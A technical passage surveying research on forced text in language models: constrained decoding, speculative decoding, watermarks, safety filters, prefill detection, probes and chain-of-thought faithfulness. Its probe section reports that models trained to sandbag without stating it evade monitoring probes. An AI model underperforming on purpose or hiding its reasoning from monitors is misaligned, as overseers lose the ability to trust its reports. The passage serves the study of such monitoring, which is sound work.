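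When developers require JSON, they request it in the prompt and enforce it with a mask. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the two effects separately. Across six open models and four formats, the request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. Most of the loss disappeared when the model answered freely first and put the answer into the format in a second step. Three recent closed models lost no accuracy on average from the request. However, one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, lost 59 points on mathematics when a mask enforced XML, though not JSON, because it wrote placeholders where it should have calculated.

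Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that masking tokens in an answer can't make the correct answer less likely, provided that the mask permits it and that the prompt, the reasoning before the answer and the expected format stay the same. This is because masking divides a valid answer's probability by the share of probability that the mask leaves in place at each step, and those shares are never above 1.

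This is compatible with the bias described above. Suppose the correct answer in the example is b followed by its valid ending. Masking raises the probability of that answer slightly, from 0.36 to 0.40, but restricting the model's distribution to valid outputs would raise it to 0.86. The proof compares masking with a system in which every invalid output counts as a failure, and masking does better by that standard even when it misses most of the possible gain.

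Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models and found that masking matched or improved accuracy given the same prompts. The most consistent gains, up to 17.4 percent, came from masks that also contained information about the answer, such as that it had exactly four letters. The researchers also forced some models to begin their reasoning with "Let's think step by step". This generally helped, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on competition mathematics by 6.6 percent.

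The newest opposing evidence is in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026). With the task, random seeds and format held fixed, masking lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. Asking for JSON had a smaller effect and improved accuracy in two of the three models. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) reports larger changes in both directions. Masking raised one weak model's score from 0 to 75 percent but lowered Hermes-4-405B's first-attempt score from 92.5 to 35 percent.

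Scoring explains part of the disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer in the wrong format as an error, which favors masking. Lee and colleagues try to recover such answers, so masking does not raise the score by fixing the format. Another factor is whether the mask covers the reasoning, because the proof does not apply to reasoning that the mask has changed. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that small models often need to write down intermediate results, and that a rigid format can leave them with a valid output but a wrong answer. The evidence favors letting the model reason freely and masking only the final answer. Masking everything harms some models much more than others, so developers need to measure the effect on their own models.

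### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding speeds up generation and preserves the model's distribution exactly, even though it constantly replaces tokens. A small draft model writes several tokens, and the large target model computes probabilities for all of them in a single pass, which takes much less time than generating them one by one. The engine then checks the draft tokens in order. Let S be the draft model's probability for a token and P the target model's. The engine accepts the token with probability P/S, or always if P is larger than S. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement, giving each token a weight of P − S if that is positive and zero otherwise.

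Suppose the draft model gives tokens A and B probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the target model gives each 0.5. The draft model proposes A in 80 percent of cases, and the engine accepts it with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so A is the result in 50 percent of all cases. In the other 30 percent, the engine rejects A and replaces it with B, the only token to which the target model gives a higher probability than the draft model does. The draft model proposes B in the remaining 20 percent of cases, and the engine always accepts it. B is therefore also the result in 30 + 20 = 50 percent of cases.

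The same calculation works for any number of tokens. Acceptance gives each token the smaller of its draft and target probabilities, and replacement adds the rest of its probability under P. Because this holds after every prefix, the whole text follows the target model's distribution, apart from small rounding differences. The replacements override the draft model's tokens, but the finished text is on-policy for the target model.

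Approximately aligned decoding uses this test to decide how far to go back after an error. It treats the text generated before the error as a draft, and the distribution without that error as the target. The method is approximate because it runs the test only after an error, whereas an exact method would have to check every output.

### Watermarks

A watermark lets anyone with the secret key test whether a text came from a particular model. One design leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and replaces the random noise used in sampling with values computed from the key and the preceding tokens. These values look random to anyone without the key.

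The Gumbel-max construction, which picks the token with the highest sum of log probability and noise, suits watermarking well. An equivalent version gives each token a number *u* between 0 and 1 and picks the token with the largest *u*^(1/*p*), where *p* is the token's probability. The detector recomputes *u* for every token in a text and takes the average. In text written without the key, the average is about 0.5. For a token that the watermarked model picked, the expected value of *u* is 1/(1 + *p*), which is 0.67 if the token had a probability of 0.5. At a probability of 0.99 it is only 0.503, so predictable text carries almost no watermark.

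This preserves the distribution only on average over all possible keys, meaning that the engine picks each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it. With one fixed key, the same preceding tokens always produce the same noise and the same choice. If a phrase recurs within a text, its noise recurs too, which can distort even a single answer. Schemes that never reuse noise within an answer preserve the distribution of that answer as a whole, but two answers to the same prompt may still be identical. Some cryptographic schemes offer a stronger guarantee, that nobody without the key can feasibly distinguish even a large collection of answers from ordinary ones.

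The difference matters for experiments because a hundred rollouts from one prefix, all with the same key and noise, would be identical, and the usual standard error would be meaningless.

Other watermarks change the probabilities. A common design uses the key to put about half the vocabulary on a list and makes the listed tokens more likely. Suppose each token has an even chance of being listed, and the engine multiplies the probability of listed tokens by 4 before rescaling. If one token has a probability of 0.9 and its only rival has 0.1, the first token's average probability over all keys is 0.87. Averaging doesn't restore the original distribution because a likely token loses more probability when only its rival is listed than it gains when its rival is the one left off.

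### Rules that limit their own distortion

A safety filter must change the model's distribution to work, but it can still avoid altering answers that were already safe. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that limits such unnecessary interventions. For each candidate token, the filter estimates the probability that the model would complete the answer safely after that token. This probability is the same as *c*, with safety in place of grammar. The filter rejects the token if the estimate is below a threshold *t*.

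Among answers that would have been safe anyway, the share that the filter alters is at most

*t*/(1 − *t*) × the average of (1 − *p*)/*p*,

where *p* is the model's probability of answering a given prompt safely, and the average runs over the prompts behind those safe answers. If *p* is 0.9 for every prompt, a threshold of 0.3 alters at most 5 percent of safe answers and a threshold of 0.5 at most 11 percent. The limit exists because most answers whose chance of ending safely drops to 30 percent do end unsafely, so only a few safe answers can have passed through such a low point.

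The proof assumes that the filter has access to the true probabilities. In practice, a small classifier estimates them from the model's internal states, and the developer uses a separate collection of safe answers to set a threshold at which the filter should alter no more than a chosen share of safe answers. In tests, the actual share stayed close to the chosen one. The proportion of harmless answers rose from 84 to 93.5 percent on one set of prompts, from 76 to 93.5 percent on a second and from 86 to 92.5 percent on a third. But the settings that produced these gains allowed the filter to alter 45, 85 and 65 percent of safe answers, so the guarantee was loose where the gains were largest. The guarantee also limits only how often the filter alters safe answers, and an altered answer may differ from the original by one word or completely.

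*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) presents a method to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted text. It pairs a capable model, whose training data may include such text, with a weaker "safe" model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed material. At each step, the engine uses the distribution closest to the capable model's that stays within a set divergence from the safe model's. Suppose the capable model gives the next word of a famous novel a probability of 0.99, while the safe model gives it 0.5, and only one other word is possible. A divergence limit of 0.2 nats then reduces the word's probability to about 0.8.

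The divergences at successive steps add up, so the step budgets also limit the divergence of the whole text. Steps at which the models agree use little of the budget, and the engine carries the rest over to later steps. The engine starts with a smaller budget if the prompt contains words to which the capable model assigns a much higher probability than the safe model does, since this suggests that the capable model has memorized the source.

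He and colleagues paired Llama 3.1 70B with a safe model of 1.8 billion parameters. At settings that closed at least 75 percent of the gap in copying between the two models, the pair scored up to 0.53 for factual accuracy and 4.02 out of 5 for fluency. The best competing method scored 0.44 and 3.77, and the safe model alone scored 0.09 and 3.0. Generation took about 1.1 times as long as with Llama alone.

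The guarantee offers less protection as the budget grows. If a passage has a total surprise of *s* nats under the safe model, a divergence of *K* nats limits its probability to at most (*K* + 0.69)/*s*. For a 50-token passage with an average surprise of 3 nats per token, *s* is 150. At a budget of 0.1 nats per token, the chance that the output opens with this passage is below 4 percent. At 1 nat per token the limit is 34 percent, and at 3 nats there is no limit. Experiments by He and colleagues used budgets from 0.1 to 20 nats per token. At the higher settings, the guarantee does not cover such a passage, so any reduction in copying it is an experimental result.

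## How a model's predictions and internal states respond to forced text

Forced text can visibly change what a model writes, as in the story about lizards. It can also make the model's prediction of each word less certain, even when the answer reads normally. Researchers measure this uncertainty with entropy, the average surprise (−ln p) of a next-token distribution. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.90 nats. If there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.06 nats.

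### Models are more certain when they continue their own text

A chatbot's next-token predictions usually have very low entropy while it writes an answer. Asvin G. and Lindsey found a median of 0.02 nats for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on its own answers, about the entropy of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 99.7 and 0.3 percent. On web text without chat formatting, the median was 1.74 nats, the entropy of a choice among nearly six equally likely tokens.

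These two kinds of text differ in subject and format as well as authorship. To isolate authorship, the researchers collected answers to the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work, from five models with 27 to 72 billion parameters: Llama, Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2, DeepSeek and Yi-1.5. Each model then processed all the answers in its own assistant turn, where another model's answer is in effect one long prefill. The researchers recorded the entropy at every token.

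Each of the five models had its lowest entropy on its own answers, so Llama's greater certainty on its own text cannot be explained simply by that text being easier to predict. The base version of Llama, which has had no post-training, had nearly the same entropy whoever wrote the answer. The post-trained version still had lower entropy on its own text when the answers appeared in the user's turn or without any control tokens, but the difference was largest in the assistant turn.

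The effect also depends on model size. In a comparison of eleven models, it was essentially absent at about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. According to the paper's abstract, entropy is three to four times lower on a model's own text "across model families and size classes", but the size comparison doesn't support this for the smallest models.

To find out when the effect appears in training, Asvin G. and Lindsey tested OLMo-3 32B, whose developers published a version from each stage. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimization then trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, the final stage, rewards answers that a program can check.

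| OLMo-3 version | Entropy on its own text, assistant turn | Entropy on its own text, user turn or no chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | About the same as on other models' text | About the same |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Lower | Higher |
| After preference optimization | Lower | Lower |
| After reinforcement learning | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with the largest widening |

The effect appears surprisingly early, within the first two training stages. These stages use text that the model didn't write, so a model can become more certain after its own outputs without having trained on them. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that training only on assistant turns makes the model more confident in those turns. Its answers then contain fewer surprising tokens, which makes its next predictions even more confident. They consider this explanation incomplete.

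They call the effect implicit recognition, but a familiar style could also lower entropy without the model identifying itself as the author. When all five models wrote as pirates or as scientists, each still had its lowest entropy on its own text. When Llama alone was tested with eight personas, its entropy was lowest when it read text under the same persona it had used to write it, and lowest of all for the default assistant. A prefill from the same model can therefore raise entropy if the model wrote it under different instructions.

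### How one token changes the next prediction

Whole answers differ in too many ways to show what a single forced token does. In a more controlled experiment, Asvin G. and Lindsey kept the context fixed and changed only the token that followed it:

1. Run the model on the context and record the entropy *H* of its next-token distribution.
2. Choose a token from that distribution, append it to the context and record its surprise *S*.
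3. Run the model again and record the new entropy *H*′.
4. Repeat with tokens at 20 different ranks, from the most likely to much less likely ones.

When an engine samples at a temperature of 1, the average surprise of the sampled token equals the entropy. The difference *S* − *H* therefore shows how much more surprising a token is than the model's own uncertainty would suggest. Across many contexts, the results roughly followed a straight line:

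(*H*′ − *H*)/*H* ≈ *a* × (*S* − *H*)/*H* + *β*.

Here *a* measures how sensitive the entropy is to excess surprise, and *β* is the change in entropy after a token exactly as surprising as expected. Suppose *H* is 2 nats, *a* is 0.2 and *β* is 0. A token with a surprise of 5 nats has a relative excess of 1.5, so the entropy rises by 30 percent to 2.6 nats. A surprise of 2 nats leaves the entropy unchanged, and a surprise of 1 nat lowers it to 1.8 nats.

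The researchers fitted the line in three settings: the post-trained Llama at the start of its answers to 20 chat prompts, the same model on 50 passages of web text, and the base model on those passages. The sensitivity *a* was similar in all three. The intercept *β* was close to zero on web text for both models but strongly negative under chat formatting. If *β* is −0.4 in the example, the entropy falls to 1.2 nats after the expected token and to 1.8 nats after the surprising one. So under chat formatting, entropy may fall after a forced token but still be higher than it would have been after an ordinary token.

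The negative intercept may be partly due to where the researchers measured it. The opening word of an answer often determines its form, which could reduce uncertainty more than a word in the middle of a web page. The line also comes from tokens within the model's distribution, so it may not hold for a choice as unlikely as "Lizards". Surprise also rises after forced words in Cetoli's word-swap benchmark, which uses much stranger substitutions.

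The next experiment tested whether an internal signal of surprise causes the change. Asvin G. and Lindsey grouped Llama's internal states by the surprise of the token the model had just read, and averaged each group. They steered the model by moving its states in the first 40 of its 80 layers halfway towards one of these averages. No token changed, but steering towards the high-surprise averages raised the entropy of the next prediction, and steering towards the low-surprise averages lowered it. Over a comparable range, the change in output was about as large as the range itself.

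Llama's internal states also contain a record of the model's entropy. Steering that record across a range of 0.93 nats changed the actual entropy by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 nats on web text. Information can therefore be easy to read from a model's internal states but have little effect on its output. The surprise signal does have an effect, although the researchers have not found the mechanism that links it to entropy.

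### Topics settled before the first word

A forced token may fit the prompt and still conflict with what the model was about to write. Asvin G. and Lindsey tested this with eight pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair left the topic open, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and the other named a topic, such as haggis. They sampled 50 answers to each open prompt. For all eight, the post-trained Llama chose the same topic more often than the base model did and named fewer different topics, so its choice was largely settled when it began to write.

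The researchers then forced the answers to both prompts in a pair to begin with the same few words, such as "Haggis is", taken from the model's own answer to the specific prompt. They sampled ten continuations per condition and averaged the entropy over tokens 6 to 300. The post-trained model had higher entropy after the open prompt in every subject. One sentence in the body of the paper states the opposite, but the figure, abstract and discussion all match this result.

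The forced words were identical, so the difference must come from how they relate to the prompt. The post-trained model may have already favored another food. This is more likely than the open prompt leaving more to say, because the base model showed the reverse pattern, with lower entropy after the open prompt. If the post-trained model had already favored another food, a prefill can be off-policy even when the model wrote every word of it and the words answer the question, and its wording alone would not reveal the conflict.

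### What a model compares when asked about a prefill

Entropy is an indirect sign that forced text has affected a model. A model can also answer direct questions about the forced text, and two experiments show which internal states its answers depend on.

Lindsey's 2025 paper, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, reports the earlier experiment. In one case, the experimenter gave Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence about a painting hanging crookedly, asked for the word that came to mind, and forced the answer "bread". In the next turn, the experimenter asked whether the model had meant to say that. The model apologized and called it an accident.

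The model could have reached this answer by rereading the conversation and seeing that "bread" made no sense. It could also have used its internal states from before the forced word, which include information about what it was going to say. To distinguish these possibilities, Lindsey added a pattern of internal activity that represents "bread" to the model's states while it processed the original sentence. The text stayed the same, but the model now accepted "bread" as intended. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) reports that the model also justified the word by inventing a short story in which it followed the line about the painting.

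Lindsey repeated the test with 50 random pairs of sentences and forced words and measured how often the model called its answer an accident. Planting the matching concept substantially reduced this apology rate, but only in a limited range of layers, with the largest effect slightly more than halfway through the model. The experiment had several controls:

- In some runs, Lindsey planted no concept or the concept of an unrelated word. The reported reduction is relative to whichever of these baselines had the lower apology rate.
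- In others, Lindsey planted the matching concept only in the later question about whether the word was an accident. This did not produce a similar reduction.
- Lindsey also asked the model to copy out the original sentence, to check that the planted concept had not overwritten it.

Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest reductions among the Claude models tested, and many others showed smaller ones. The comparison uses the best layer and strength for each model, so it shows how far the method can change a model's answer, not how often a typical setting would. The capacity also seems unreliable, since Opus 4.1 detected a planted concept in only about 20 percent of trials in a related test.

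Asvin G. and Lindsey later tested Llama by altering its cache. They told the model there was a 50 percent chance that researchers had written the start of its answer. Llama had to answer a question, examine its answer and end with a verdict of "prefilled" or "not prefilled". They then replaced the cache entries for the user's open prompt with entries computed from a specific prompt. For example, the user still asked for any food in the conversation, but the cache entries came from a request to describe haggis.

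In one version, Llama had chosen its own topic and correctly reported no prefill. For each of the eight subjects, at least one starting point for the replacement made it wrongly report a prefill. Starting at the first generated token caused this error in five of the eight. In the other version, the answer began with a prefill about the specific topic. This version used only the five subjects in which a short prefill reliably triggered detection, with probabilities of a "prefilled" verdict from 0.56 to 0.99. The replacement lowered the probability to 0.16 for the chemical element and below 0.01 for the other four subjects.

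The swap still worked when it took effect after the model had finished the answer and was about to examine it. This is consistent with Lindsey's control, in which a concept planted after the forced word made no difference. The late swap changed stored states for the user's prompt, which came before the answer, while Lindsey's control changed only the states for the later question. In both experiments, the model's verdict depended on the content stored at positions before the forced text, which the model could use when it gave that verdict.

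Asvin G. and Lindsey describe that content as the model's intention. Their swap doesn't fully establish this, because the cache entries for "Describe haggis" also contain the request. An answer about pizza would look wrong beside that request whether or not the model had planned to write about haggis. Lindsey's experiment is better evidence for a stored intention because the planted concept was not part of the request. The initial detections in Llama also suggest that the model does more than check the answer against the question, since haggis is a good answer to a request for any food.

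The verdict does not seem to depend on the surprise signal. The researchers split the effect of the swapped cache into the part along the internal directions for surprise and entropy, and the remainder. Adding only the first part left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the remainder reproduced the full effect. A model could therefore fail to report a prefill that had raised its entropy, so experimenters can't use its verdict to show that the forced text had no effect. Napa and colleagues, among others, have tested explicit detection on longer and more varied edits.

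### Fluent text can disturb predictions more than random tokens

Surprise measures how poorly a forced token fits the text before it, but not how well it fits the text after it. A token can fit one well and the other poorly. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*. At each of 20,000 positions in human writing, they replaced 32 tokens with either text generated by GPT-2-medium or random tokens, then returned to the original text. They measured how much the replacement raised the surprise of the first human token after it.

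| Replacement | Average surprise of the replacement tokens (nats) | Rise in surprise at the next human token (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled from GPT-2's full distribution | 3.5 | 8.7 |
| GPT-2's most likely token at each step | 1.2 | 9.6 |
| Random tokens | 13.6 | 6.4 |

A rise of 6.4 nats in surprisal divides a token's probability by about 600, and a rise of 9.6 nats divides it by about 15,000. The return to the human passage was hardest to predict after the most predictable text. The order was the same for a second small model, SmolLM2-135M.

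Fluent text probably has this effect because it makes a specific continuation likely. If the inserted passage moves the story to a new place, the model predicts that the next sentence will stay there. Random tokens carry little usable information, so the model can still base its predictions on the earlier text. A training experiment by Yuan and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained models to predict clean text with replacement tokens in the context, and separately varied how well each token fitted the text before and after it. Tokens that fitted the earlier text better did slightly less harm when they also fitted the text that followed, but more harm when they did not.

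A model can also learn during training to discount unreliable context. When Yuan and colleagues marked every replaced token in the input, the models recovered about 40 percent of the prediction accuracy lost to the replacements. The models recovered none of it when the replaced tokens stayed in the context unmarked, even though the models were no longer trained to predict them.

The measurements with GPT-2 apply better to edits that keep the original text after the change than to normal overrides, where the model writes its own continuation and can adapt it to the forced text. For example, an experimenter might insert a step into a chain of thought and leave the later steps in place. A plausible but irrelevant step might then lower the probability the model assigns to those later steps more than a string of nonsense would. Researchers would need to test this on current models, because GPT-2-medium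 and SmolLM2-135M are far smaller and have had no post-training as chatbots.

Nonsense tokens also appear without any override. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer et al., 2026) describes chains of thought interrupted by a single Tibetan or Chinese character, or by a reserved but unused vocabulary token. In its examples, the token was unrelated to the text before it, and the text after it mostly continued as if the token were not there. This is consistent with the GPT-2 result that random tokens are comparatively easy to disregard.

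The researchers found these tokens by flagging those whose log probability was at least 2 nats below that of a uniform draw from the 262,272-token vocabulary, which means a probability below about one in two million. Such tokens turn up because each answer is long and the thousands of very unlikely tokens have a noticeable combined probability. Entropy rose sharply around the flagged tokens, but the high entropy may be mostly a cause of them, since very unlikely tokens are drawn more often when the distribution is already spread out. The rise therefore doesn't show that the tokens confused the model.

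In the worst version of the model tested, 19.9 percent of responses contained a flagged token. Min-p sampling, which removes tokens whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's, cut this to 0.1 percent when the fraction was one in 100,000. Even easily ignored tokens can do damage over time. When a chain of thought reaches a correct answer, reinforcement learning rewards all of it, including any stray tokens, so the model can learn to produce more of them.

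### Exposure bias

Researchers were concerned about unfamiliar prefixes long before they used prefills to study chatbots. Exposure bias is the mismatch between training on human-written text and generating from the model's own text. A small error puts the model in a context it has seldom seen, which makes another error more likely. One remedy from 2015, scheduled sampling, replaced some tokens in the training context with the model's own samples and kept the original tokens as targets. Yuan and colleagues cite a theoretical objection from the same year that this training objective is improper, meaning that a model that predicts the true distribution may not get the best score.

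*Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) attributes the decline of long outputs to small sampling errors that push the model further and further from familiar text. In its test, which required models to write 16,000 tokens, quality scores under the most stable sampling rule fell from just over 5 to about 2.5 at temperatures of both 1 and 2. But that rule typically left only one or two tokens to choose from, so bad draws should have been rare. The models may also have lacked enough material to fill that length.

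Measurements by Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that errors do not have to accumulate. When the base version of Llama continued web text, its entropy stayed roughly level at a temperature of 1, fell over time at lower temperatures and rose at a higher one. An engine that often picks unlikely tokens can therefore make a model more uncertain, while ordinary sampling need not.

### Whether probes trained on forced text work on natural text

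A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal states and predicts something about the text, such as whether a claim is false. Training one takes many labelled examples, and natural errors can be rare or hard to label. Researchers often write or edit examples instead and run the model over them as forced text. But the probe is only useful if it also works when the model makes its own mistakes.

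*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) tested this on three tasks in which an answer had to agree with a source. The natural examples were answers sampled from Llama 2 13B, with errors marked by human annotators. The artificial examples were human-written answers, with either the answer or the source edited to create a conflict. The scores below are for natural errors only. F1 combines the share of errors that a probe detects with the share of its detections that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

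| Task | F1, probe trained on natural errors | F1, probe trained on artificial errors | F1, random guesses at the best rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Dialogue | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The probe trained on artificial errors did no better than guessing on restaurant descriptions, although the same kind of probe scored 0.99 on artificial test examples. Testing it only on forced text would therefore have overstated how well it works on restaurant descriptions.

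Besides being forced, the artificial answers were written by people and contained different kinds of errors. CH-Wang and colleagues found that probes on Llama 2 7B and 70B detected errors in the 13B model's answers about as well as probes on the 13B model itself. Those answers were forced text for the 7B and 70B models, but the errors in them came from a language model.

More recent evidence also suggests that forcing alone does little harm to some probes. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes on five models to find invented names, dates and citations. They scored each probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random invented item above a random real one, where 0.5 is guessing. A probe's AUC on another model's answers was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUC on its own model's answers. Probes for Mistral-Small-24B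 trained on text from Llama-3.1-8B also scored within 0.02 of those trained on Mistral's own text.

An invented citation is false whoever wrote it, so this kind of probe may not need information about the author. Authorship should matter more when a probe is meant to detect something about the model itself, such as whether it gave a wrong answer despite having the right one. *HACK* (2025) studied errors of this kind and found that they differ between models. A probe trained on examples specific to a model detected that model's errors better than one trained on a general dataset.

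Forced text can also make a behavior too easy for a probe to detect by stating it outright. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) examined probes for bias, flattery and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Removing text that revealed the behavior, such as instructions or reasoning that mentioned it, lowered the AUC by 0.08 to 0.38. On models trained to sandbag without writing that they were doing so, the AUC was 0.51, compared with 0.89 when the revealing text was present. A probe trained on a prefill such as "I will answer this wrongly on purpose" might learn to detect the sentence and miss sandbagging when a model writes no such sentence.

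There is also some evidence that a model's internal signals depend on whether it wrote the text. Asvin G. and Lindsey compared Llama's states in conversations containing its own replies with its states when those replies were replaced by a small Qwen model's. The directions that tracked surprise and entropy were nearly perpendicular in the two cases, although the model and chat format were the same. A linear probe measures activity along one fixed direction, so an uncertainty probe fitted to forced replies could miss much of the signal in replies the model sampled itself. Training a probe on forced text can still save effort, especially for factual errors, but the probe should be tested on text the model sampled itself.

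## Measuring how much one token or sentence decides the outcome

Researchers measure how much one part of a text determines the outcome by changing that part, letting the model finish, and recording how often the final answer changes. In early experiments, they edited a chain of thought and looked at the answer that followed. Later experiments compare many rollouts that start before a single token or sentence with many that start after it.

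### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* whether a chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. They could not observe the real process, so they tried to rule out specific ways the text could mislead. One is post-hoc reasoning, which a model writes after its answer is settled.

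| Edit | Possibility under test | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short and ask for the answer | The reasoning is post-hoc | The answer changes |
| Put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue | The reasoning is post-hoc | The answer changes |
| Replace the reasoning with rows of dots | Extra tokens help by allowing more computation, whatever they contain | Accuracy is no better than without reasoning |
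| Paraphrase the start of the reasoning and let the model continue | The exact wording carries hidden information | Accuracy is as good as with the original wording |

The main tests used a chatbot with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, the model wrote 100 chains of thought, mostly three to six sentences long. The researchers scored the first two edits by plotting how often the answer stayed the same against the position of the edit and taking the area above the curve. The score is 0 if the answer never changed, and 0.1 if a tenth of the answers changed at every position.

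Scores for cutting the reasoning short ranged from 0.02 on easy school science questions to 0.44 on algebra problems, and scores for inserting mistakes ranged from 0.07 to 0.52. Putting dots in place of the reasoning did not improve accuracy, and paraphrasing the reasoning hardly reduced it. On seven of the eight question sets, reasoning changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's.

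A changed answer is good evidence that the model uses its reasoning, but an unchanged answer is harder to interpret. On the easy science questions, the model scored 96 percent with or without a chain of thought, so it could have relied on its reasoning in normal runs and still found the same answers without it. A model that gives the same answer after an inserted mistake may have ignored the reasoning, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it.

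Lanham and colleagues used dots to test whether extra computation explains the gain in accuracy. Later researchers used them to judge whether an individual chain of thought is faithful. The version in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole chain with a single "..." and counts the reasoning as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. This test also labels faithful reasoning unfaithful if the model could have reached the same answer without it.

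### Forking tokens

These edits show whether the reasoning matters, but not which token in it decides the answer. To find out, Bigelow and colleagues apply their method of forcing likely tokens and averaging the branches at every position of an answer:

1. Generate one answer, the base path, and record the next-token distribution at every position.
2. At each position, force every token with a probability of at least 5 percent, up to ten tokens, and sample 30 rollouts from each.
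3. Use a second model to extract the final answer from each rollout, and combine the branches into one weighted distribution of answers per position.
4. Measure how far each of these distributions is from the one at the start, and use a statistical model to look for sudden jumps.

A forking token is one where choosing a likely alternative would lead to a very different outcome. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely one until the 34th token, where the model wrote "Mia". From then on, nearly all sampled continuations ended with Mia Sara, who was born on June 19 of a different year. Some forks were less obvious, as in a school mathematics problem where the most likely answer was $3,528 after an opening parenthesis and $504 after the word "by".

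The researchers tested GPT-3.5 on about 30 questions from each of seven tasks. They found at least one jump in 63 percent of answers on a task of joining the last letters of names, 43 percent on exam questions and 27 percent on school mathematics. Jumps appeared in 7 percent of short stories and in none of the answers to simple puzzles about coin flips.

A second analysis estimated the chance of generating an answer without a fork. At each position, the researchers added up the probabilities of all alternative tokens that would greatly change the distribution of answers. With only two possible answers, the change had to be at least 42 percentage points. If such tokens have a combined probability of 3 percent at each of 50 positions, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.97⁵⁰, or 22 percent. The average chance for each task ranged from 13 to 33 percent. It was 20 percent for the coin puzzles,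 even though their base paths had no jumps. A path can therefore look stable even when many unlikely tokens along it would have greatly changed the distribution of answers.

The method takes a lot of compute, about a million tokens per answer. The paper also describes weighting each rollout by its own probability. This would count likely continuations twice, since they already appear more often in a random sample, and a single very likely rollout could outweigh the other 29. This weighting may have caused some of the jumps.

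Treating every high-entropy position as a fork takes less compute, but Pang, Cao and Luo (2025) found in *Reasoning Pattern Matters* that it mislabels harmless choices of wording, such as "company" or "company's". They used entropy only to pick five candidate positions in each answer. At each position, they forced the three likeliest alternatives and sampled ten rollouts from each. They counted the position as a fork if, for any alternative, more than half the rollouts ended with a different answer from the original. Their task was to decide whether two figures in company reports refer to the same fact, and one real fork was the choice between "2024" and "2023".

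This test has its own weakness, because it includes no rollouts from the original token. If the model would change its answer 60 percent of the time whichever token comes next, the test still reports a fork.

The problem with entropy also appears in long chains of thought. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) examines a single chain from OLMo-3.1-32B-Think that ended with the correct answer, using 16 rollouts per position to estimate the model's chance of success. Six of the ten positions chosen by entropy came after that estimate had settled at 100 percent, when only the wording was still open.

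Entropy can miss turning points too. In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) found single tokens in seven models at which the chance of a correct answer drops sharply. They classified these tokens by entropy and by whether each was the model's most likely choice. In one class, deterministic cliffs, the model goes wrong without being uncertain.

*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports large differences in length and accuracy depending on whether a chain of thought begins with "Okay", "Let" or "To". *Beyond the Opening* (2026) also finds a lasting effect on length, though the effect is weaker on programming problems.

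### How much a sentence matters

A long chain of thought contains thousands of tokens, so testing each one is rarely practical. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) tested sentences instead. They used a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and ten mathematics problems that the smaller model solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect chain. The chains averaged 144 sentences.

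Their first measure, forced-answer importance, resembles the early cuts. They stopped the model after each sentence, forced the opening words of a final answer and sampled 100 answers. A sentence counted as important if adding it changed the distribution of answers a lot. Sentences containing calculations scored highest on this measure.

However, an immediate answer can differ from the one the model would reach if it kept reasoning. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It began by counting five digits at four bits each, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three bits. If the experimenter forced an answer right after the initial count, the model would presumably say 20, even if it would usually go on to find the mistake.

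The second measure, counterfactual importance, lets the model finish its reasoning:

1. Sample 100 rollouts from just before the sentence, so that the model writes something else in its place, and 100 from just after it.
2. From the first set, keep only the rollouts in which the replacement has a different meaning. A separate model scores how similar the two sentences are, and a score below the median for all pairs counts as different.
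3. Calculate the divergence between the two distributions of final answers.

As a formula,

importance(*S*) = D[ P(answer | *S* replaced by a different sentence) ‖ P(answer | *S*) ],

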